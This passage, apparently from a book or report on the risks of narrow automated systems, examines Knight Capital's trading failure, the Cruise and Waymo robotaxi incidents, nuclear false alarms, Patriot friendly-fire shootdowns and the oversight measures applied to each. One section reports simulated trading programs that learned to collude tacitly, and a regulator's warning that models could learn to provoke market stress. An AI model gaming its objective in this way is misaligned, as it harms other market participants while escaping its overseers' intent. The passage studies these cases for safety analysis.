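Giving each program a better grasp of consequences would only partly have helped. A program that detected that it was pushing down the price would have slowed the original sale. But the firms that withdrew were responding to danger, and because many left at once, individual shares had no buyers. One firm's departure hardly affects a large market, so even a trader who understood the consequences might reasonably have left to avoid losses.

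### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's accident began inside a single firm. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case, attributes it to a chain of small oversights.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and never checked whether Power Peg still worked.

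In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code, and no second person checked. On that server, the marker still started Power Peg, which no longer had a way to detect when it should stop.

Before trading opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

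In about 45 minutes, Knight acquired $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares short. Its trades also disrupted prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Counting the shares already bought is part of an order router's task, so the failure was more basic than not grasping consequences. A simple counter would have prevented the loss without any understanding of markets. Nobody intended the harm, and Knight bore most of the cost itself, which gives other trading firms a strong reason to avoid the same mistake.

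### What changes when trading systems learn

Investigators could find the 9% rule and the old Power Peg code because someone had written them down. A trained system's behaviour is spread across its parameters, so a similar investigation would be harder. But training could remove some flaws. A program trained to get a good price could learn to slow down when its own sales push the price lower, though it would still ignore losses to everyone else unless its objective included them.

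Trading programs can also learn harmful interactions that nobody programmed. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji placed learning programs in a simulated market. The programs learned to trade less aggressively against each other and earn higher profits, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. In some settings they did this by punishing rivals that traded more aggressively. In others they shared a learning error, in which they stopped trying an aggressive strategy after bad luck with it. This made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. These were simple programs in a small artificial market, so the experiment shows only that such behaviour is possible.

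The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that widespread use of the same few models or data sources could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also said a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Such a model would predict its own effect on the market, which Waddell & Reed's program ignored, and would do more damage as a result.

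Some evidence points the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve repeated classic herding experiments with large language models in place of people. The models followed the crowd less than people had and relied more on their own information. But the researchers could induce them to herd by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. These were general models in a laboratory game, and it is not known how they would behave alongside thousands of fast, specialised programs.

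### Circuit breakers, order checks and kill switches

A circuit breaker halts trading after a sharp price movement. The best argument for it is the five-second pause in 2010, although Aldrich and colleagues question whether the pause caused the recovery. Market-wide breakers existed that day, but prices didn't fall far enough to trigger them. Within weeks the SEC approved a trial that paused trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A later system also blocks trades outside a moving price band.

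Circuit breakers have had mixed results since then. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, American market-wide breakers halted trading on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though prices often kept falling. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt. A breaker also needs an authority that can stop everyone at once, and there would be no such authority if the automated systems of two hostile armies were escalating against each other.

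Pre-trade checks stop a bad order before it reaches the market. The SEC had required them since 2011, so Knight lost the money because it failed to follow an existing rule. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

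Partial checks limited but did not prevent a later accident at Citigroup. In May 2022 a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls automatically blocked $255 billion of it. This block worked far better than the long list of warnings, which the trader was able to dismiss, and the rest of the order went to a selling program. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and several European indices briefly fell.

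A kill switch cuts a malfunctioning system off from the market. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to have one. A kill switch might have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars, but only if someone had been ready to use it, and Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect. There is little public evidence on how well kill switches work, because a firm that stops a fault in time rarely has a large loss to report. Kill switches are better suited to a fault at one firm than to a market-wide panic, because many firms disconnecting at once would remove buyers, as the automatic pauses did in 2010.

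## Driverless cars and errors copied across a fleet

The cars in a driverless taxi fleet run much the same software, so a mistake in one is usually a mistake in all of them. Knight Capital had the opposite weakness, and lost its money because one of its eight servers ran different code from the rest. The best driverless cars also seem to crash far less often than the drivers they replace, which makes it harder to defend the claim that narrow AI is dangerous in itself.

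### The San Francisco collision of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After one of them dragged a pedestrian along the street, the company hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise filed both reports with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timings from both reports into one sequence.

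At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver then fled.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
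|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a wheel then runs over her |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

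### Why pulling over did harm

After a collision, the car's software estimated the location of the impact and chose a response. If the car had hit a person head-on, it should have made an emergency stop. After a milder side impact, it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane, which normally makes everyone safer because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash.

The software classified the collision as a side impact. In the last moments, the car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidar (sensors that measure distance with lasers), which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. Even after a side impact, the car had no need to move, since it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the lane edge wrong, so it drove on to find a better place to stop.

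The software never recognized that a person was under the car. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software treated the mismatch between the wheels as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

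Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the car was working as its developers had built it. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. This comparison is unusually direct evidence that a gap in the car's understanding added harm, because the street, the victim and the first collision are the same in both cases.

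Driverless cars still differ from the robotic mower that cannot tell a hedgehog from a flowerpot. Cruise's developers had written a rule for collisions with people, and the car would have stayed where it was if it had located the woman correctly. The car's behaviour depended on what would happen to a pedestrian, but only when it perceived the scene accurately. Better sensing might have prevented the dragging without giving the car any deeper understanding.

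Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Koopman cites calculations elsewhere in Exponent's report to argue that braking as soon as the woman entered the lane would have prevented the impact. He adds that the car had been speeding up while she crossed its path earlier, because its software predicted that she would be gone in time. Parts of the published report are redacted, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

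The dragging was easier to prevent. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for human help after any such collision, even if they block traffic. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to move off quickly because stranded ones had drawn complaints.

The police judged the Nissan's driver most at fault. Nobody at Cruise intended harm, although the company had chosen to run its cars without a safety driver who could have intervened.

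### Three weeks with the same software

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise staff who met regulators that day played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, because they expected the video to "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly. Journalists saw a version without the dragging, and Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, also omitted it.

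Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that staff had intended to mislead them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The firm also did not interview the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

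The poor disclosure mattered for safety because the rest of the fleet had the same flaw. Cruise kept its cars on the road, and its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). On 7 November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

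The chief executive may have been right that the event was rare. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* cites the company's estimate that a similar collision could have recurred as often as once every 10 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 800 years to cover that distance, but a large fleet covers it routinely. A flaw that would hardly matter in one car can therefore injure people repeatedly once a company copies it into thousands.

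### Waymo on closed freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a much larger fleet. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is a gap in the software's model of the world, and the second is a flaw in its objective. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for about five weeks, until 25 June. By 29 June all 3,871 affected cars had new software.

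After the repair, cars still entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

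On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its operating areas. At the end of the month, Waymo issued two recalls that each covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo was still working on a remedy for one of the two recalls.

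Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars entered closed lanes. The regulator acted on the risk alone, which was reasonable because road workers rely on closed lanes being free of traffic.

### Are the cars safer than people?

In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The figure covers 271 million driverless miles, as Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes. It comes from this formula:

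reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' crashes per mile)

Waymo's two numbers imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The human figure is an estimate and is harder to get right. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes the usual methods. Researchers can divide the number of crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same areas, and correct for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them. Waymo's published studies use this correction for some comparisons. For others, they count only crashes that people nearly always report, such as those that set off an airbag.

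About a third of injury crashes never reach the police, so the correction for unreported crashes adds about 50 for every 100 in the records. Most of Waymo's advantage remains without it. If the estimate of 1,026 crashes for human drivers includes the correction, removing it would leave about 684, and Waymo's cars would still have had 73% fewer.

Waymo did this analysis itself and has an obvious interest in the result. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, used a different method. They read reports of crashes involving driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. Over about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer that caused injury.

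These results rest on only 64 crashes and varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests this gap may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% higher. The researchers also had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

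There is still good evidence that Waymo's cars prevent injuries on city streets, since two methods with different weaknesses gave consistent results. It is weak evidence about freeways, which Teoh and colleagues excluded because Waymo had no driverless cars on them at the time. Crash rates also exclude near misses, so the entries into closed lanes would not have worsened Waymo's figures.

### One fault and one repair

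Many cars can fail together even when the average crash rate is low. Suppose that seven drivers approach a confusing row of cones, and each has a one in ten chance of misreading it. If their mistakes are independent, all seven will go wrong about once in 10 million times. Seven cars with identical software in identical conditions will all go wrong about once in ten. The real difference is smaller, because drivers sometimes follow each other into the wrong lane and no two cars see quite the same scene. But seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on one day in May.

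An update can also spread a new fault. Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after a software release on 20 August 2025, and the fault remained until a release on 5 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). No collisions resulted. Austin's school district complained in a letter that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. A safety record from earlier software is therefore weaker evidence about the latest version.

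The process that copies errors across a fleet also copies repairs, whereas few human drivers learn from another driver's mistake. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April 2026, one empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. That day, the company tightened the weather limits and updated the maps for its fleet of 3,791 cars.

Waymo can do this because it owns every car and knows what software each one runs. Nobody can do the same for an attack drone in enemy hands or for model weights that strangers have downloaded. Waymo's software stays with one holder as the fleet grows, so this growth is not proliferation in the strict sense. If Waymo sold the software outright or someone stole it, the company could lose its ability to correct the copies. Central control is also a risk, because an intruder who took over the update system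 could reach the whole fleet.

### Permits, reports, recalls and limits on driving

California requires a permit from the DMV to test driverless cars or offer them to the public, and a separate permit from its utilities commission to charge for rides. The DMV can restrict a permit without withdrawing it. In November 2026 it added the freeway restriction to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo has to show that it has corrected the problem before the DMV will lift the restriction, so the burden of proof is on the company, which knows far more about its software than the regulator does.

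Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes in which the automation was running within 30 seconds of the impact. It does not require them to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 reports described only 977 separate incidents, and warned that reading reports one by one will become unworkable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion" (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). NHTSA narrowed the reporting rules in 2025, which should remove many trivial incidents. Reporting also depends on companies' honesty, as the Cruise case showed.

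A recall requires a company to describe a safety defect publicly and offer a remedy. For driverless fleets the remedy is often a software update, so the company may fix the cars before it files the formal notice. The notice still gives outsiders a record of what went wrong. They could see from Waymo's June notice that the November fault was an old one.

The remaining control is to limit where and when the cars may drive. These taxis can drive without human supervision only under set conditions, such as on certain streets or in certain weather. Keeping a car off freeways avoids distribution shift there without anyone having to solve the underlying problem, though the company loses some business. But such limits exclude only the dangers that somebody has foreseen. Cruise's car dragged the woman on an ordinary city street with a 25 mph limit, where it was allowed to drive.

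## Automated missile warning and missile defence

A computer that wrongly reports incoming nuclear missiles could endanger nearly everyone, far more people than a driverless car that misreads a street. Bundy's main example of a dumb machine that could threaten humanity was an American missile defence plan from 1983.

### The argument about Star Wars

President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. In the version Bundy describes in Communications of the ACM, satellites would detect a launch and X-ray lasers would hit the missiles from space within seconds, leaving no time for a person to check the alarm. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that would trigger the war SDI was supposed to prevent. When Bundy and others from Edinburgh met British defence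 scientists working on SDI, the scientists admitted that they agreed.

Although X-ray lasers were meant to fire at missiles rather than at a country, firing them on a false alarm might have started a war. Each laser would have drawn its power from a nuclear explosion, which Soviet commanders might have mistaken for the start of an attack.

The argument applies more directly to launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear missiles as soon as sensors report an enemy launch. Thompson argued in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* that no computer could ever make this decision reliably, because its designers would have to list in advance every situation that might affect it. The title refers to 5 October 1960, when the American warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty after a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. Borning (1987) wrote in *Computer System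 Reliability and Nuclear War* that nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act.

People can't list every situation in advance either, but they can notice that something is odd and look for another explanation. In 1960 the officers took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, far longer than SDI would have allowed.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, wrote in a letter that the critics had "no basis in computer science" for predicting that SDI would fail (McCarthy, 1985). The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was more worried that the software would let missiles through. In 1988 it saw a significant probability that the system would lose at least 90% of its performance in its first wartime use. SDI officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that the military had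 deployed earlier systems without testing them completely. The United States never built the system, so the best evidence comes from the warning systems that did exist.

### Two false alarms

The American warning system used satellites to look for the heat of a missile's engine, then radars to track the missile. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to other command posts.

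On 9 November 1979, someone at NORAD accidentally fed test data simulating a mass attack into the live system, and ten fighters took off before officers cancelled the alert. The military then spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused a false missile warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Screens at the bomber command in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more, then none, then missiles launched from land. About 100 bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the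 engines.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an investigation for the Senate, gives three reasons why officers dismissed the false warning within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the missile counts did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different counts. The display showed only a count of missiles, and the communications equipment did not check that count against the sensors.

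Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly. That conclusion is fair, but they also described "an air of confusion" afterwards and questioned whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. In 1985, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events were still occurring after the repairs.

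The best-known Soviet case was on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The Soviet Union published no inquiry, so this account relies mainly on Petrov and a retired general who revealed the incident in the 1990s.

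Petrov had much weaker evidence than the Americans had in 1980. Radar could not have detected the missiles until they were well into their flight, so the lack of a radar detection was at first only weak evidence of a false alarm. He reasoned mainly from what an attacker would want, which the satellite software did not represent. He could have been wrong, and another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine.

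### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Then

chance that an alarm is real = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 9%

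Over a million days, the system would correctly report about 10 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, because attacks are so rare. The list of suspected militants filled with civilians at a low threshold for the same reason, but attacks are much rarer than militants.

The result changes greatly if two sensors have to agree or if an attack becomes more likely:

| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
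|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one sensor | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Ordinary day, two independent sensors that must agree | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99.9% |
| Severe crisis, one sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

The second row shows why the Americans wanted both satellites and radars. Requiring the two to agree would raise the share of missed attacks from about 1% to about 2%. It would also delay the warning, because radar could detect missiles from the Soviet Union only about halfway through their 30-minute flight. A system that has to act within seconds of launch cannot wait for the radar.

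The third row is less reassuring than it looks. In a crisis, officers would have good reason to believe an alarm, so they would also be more likely to believe a false one. Borning warned that the danger would be much greater then, partly because each side might see the other preparing its forces and respond in kind. People can make this mistake without computers. One night during the Suez crisis of 1956, American commanders received four alarming reports, including one of unidentified jets over Turkey that turned out to be swans. All four were wrong or had innocent explanations, but a senior general reportedly feared that together they might set off NATO's plan for a nuclear attack.

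The real record fits the first row. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences in 18 months to evaluate possible threats to North America, nearly two a week. Only four went to the next level, which included senior officers, and none reached the level that would have involved the president.

Whether to act on an alarm also depends on what would follow. Firing back at once makes sense only if

chance the alarm is real × harm that firing at once would prevent > chance the alarm is false × harm of starting a war by mistake

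If an alarm has a 9% chance of being real, the harm prevented would have to be about ten times the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake to justify a launch. The warning computers estimated neither harm. They would have reported the same number of missiles whether the response was a telephone call or a nuclear strike, so they fail the test for grasping consequences. People did understand the consequences, and launch on warning without human approval would have removed that understanding from the decision.

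### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft. Early on 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed Nathan White, the pilot of an American F/A-18.

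The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first case. As the Tornado descended, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq had. Patriot sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

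Others in the coalition knew that the Tornado was returning by an approved route, but the Patriot crew lacked this information because much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They also hadn't loaded the codes for a second method of identification. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American inquiry put more emphasis on the aircraft's failed equipment and found that the missile crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules themselves among eight contributing factors. The British explanation is more useful, because equipment failures are inevitable and a safe system has to allow for them.

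In the second case, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) found that earlier tests had revealed the software's tendency to misclassify targets. The developers had not fully fixed the problem, and crew training did not cover it. Instead, the army taught its crews automation bias through a culture that stressed reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question".

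The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot ran largely automatically, as it would need to under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq it faced nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Two wrongful shots in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 1 in 20,500. But American crews fired on only 11 targets, so 18% of their targets were friendly. As with the invented warning system, a tiny error rate made up a large share of the shots because real threats were so rare.

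Nobody intended to kill the three airmen. Patriot had no representation of the people on board and used a radio reply as a substitute, which failed when the equipment did. But the immediate fault was in classification, Patriot's own task, and better information might have prevented the first deaths without Patriot having any deeper understanding. The crews understood what a mistake would mean, but fired because they believed what was on the screen.

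### What testing can show

Suppose that testers run a system n times under independent conditions and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that Patriot would wrongly shoot at fewer than 1 in 20,500 friendly flights, they would need about 61,500 friendly flights without such an error, more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

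Nuclear warning is much harder to test. In the earlier example, 99% of alarms on an ordinary day would be real only if a single sensor raised a false alarm no more than about once in 10 million days. Showing this by observation alone would take about 30 million days without a false alarm, or more than 80,000 years.

Simulation can provide many more trials. McCarthy cited an official SDI study's claim that simulated battles could be more complex and stressful than a real attack. Thompson answered that a simulation repeats the assumptions in the system's specification, so if the designers forgot the moon, the simulation will leave it out too. Simulation can show that software copes with a thousand missiles at once, but not how it would handle a situation that nobody thought to simulate.

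An earlier Patriot failure came during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. According to an official report quoted by The Register (2004), a Patriot battery failed to track the missile because of a software problem. A small rounding error in the system's clock grew the longer the battery stayed on. After about 100 hours the clock was off by a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels more than 500 metres, so the radar looked in the wrong place. The designers had not expected a battery to run for so long, and short tests would have missed the fault however many were run.

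Testing had revealed Patriot's classification problem before 2003, so more trials would not have saved the three airmen unless someone had acted on the results.

### The case for speed, and the spread of air defence

Dhahran also shows that failing to fire can kill more people than firing by mistake. A short-range ballistic missile arrives within minutes, and a ship's crew may have less than a minute to respond to a sea-skimming missile. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. If operators had been required to study every target carefully, some of those missiles might have got through.

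The board wanted to keep automation but recommended more human oversight, better identification of friendly aircraft, and better links between air defence systems. Hawley added that crews needed training in judgement, not just in routines. A sensible arrangement would let operators adjust the degree of automation to the conditions, so that a battery fires quickly during a missile barrage but waits for confirmation when most aircraft overhead are friendly.

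In 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted at least 89 countries with automated air defence systems. States mostly acquire these systems through official sales, since a buyer needs radars, launchers and expensive missiles as well as software, so their spread is easier to monitor than that of drone software or protein models. But buying the equipment does not provide the trained crews, identification codes and communications that keep it from hitting the wrong aircraft, and even the American army lacked some of these in 2003.

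Friendly fire shootdowns still happen. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, and that both crew members ejected safely. A shootdown alone doesn't show that automation was at fault, since people also misidentify targets. In 2003, for example, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that appeared to be an enemy one.

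The United States has also returned to the idea of defence from space. A January 2025 executive order began the programme now called Golden Dome, which includes interceptors in orbit. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2025), which campaigns for such systems, called 2025 a remarkable year for missile defence. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so interceptors that strike while they burn leave very little time for a human decision. Unlike SDI's X-ray lasers, these interceptors would not need nuclear explosions, which makes a false alarm less likely to look like an attack. But an interceptor that destroyed another country's satellite launcher by mistake could still cause a serious crisis.

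### Legal reviews and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to examine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. States conduct these reviews themselves and rarely publish them, so outsiders usually cannot tell how thorough they are.

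A legal review would probably not have prevented Patriot from shooting down friendly aircraft, because Patriot is a lawful weapon. The danger came from its settings, its crews' training and the number of friendly aircraft nearby, all of which can change after lawyers approve a design. Repeating the review after a major software update or a move to a new kind of battlefield would help only if the reviewers received the test results.

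The Pentagon has a separate policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying what level is appropriate. It also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that operators can understand. These requirements address several of the faults that Hawley found.

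US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. It exempts some systems, including those that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks while an operator supervises. Patriot would probably qualify. The exemption is reasonable, since such systems mostly shoot at missiles and have existed for decades. But it means that the weapons with the best documented record of killing friendly crews don't need the extra approval, though they still need testing and legal review. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the approval for urgent military needs.

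### AI in nuclear command

The United States, Britain and France made a political commitment in 2022 to maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command in late 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it. None of these commitments includes inspections, and inspectors would find software much harder to count than missiles.

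A promise about the final decision also allows AI in the steps before it, such as interpreting satellite images or combining reports from many sensors. Better analysis could catch errors and give leaders more time. But a trained system would face an unusual form of distribution shift. No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the system to recognise one from simulations and missile tests. Thompson's objection to simulated testing would also apply to this training.

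The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends stricter approval for riskier military uses of AI, including systems close to nuclear command. It also calls for independent reviews, records that investigators can check, and tests of how people work with the software. These tests matter because human control depends on what the person can see. In June 1980, officers could reject NORAD's numbers because some officers had direct feeds from the sensors. If software merged every feed into one assessment, an officer would still have the authority to reject a false alarm but might have no independent evidence for doing so.

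## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons like the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia and that nobody could call off after launch. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its restrictions are in five protocols, on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and each member decides which protocols to join.

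The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus. This keeps the major military powers in the talks, but it also lets any single member block a new rule. Creutz warned of this in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), six months before Russia blocked one.

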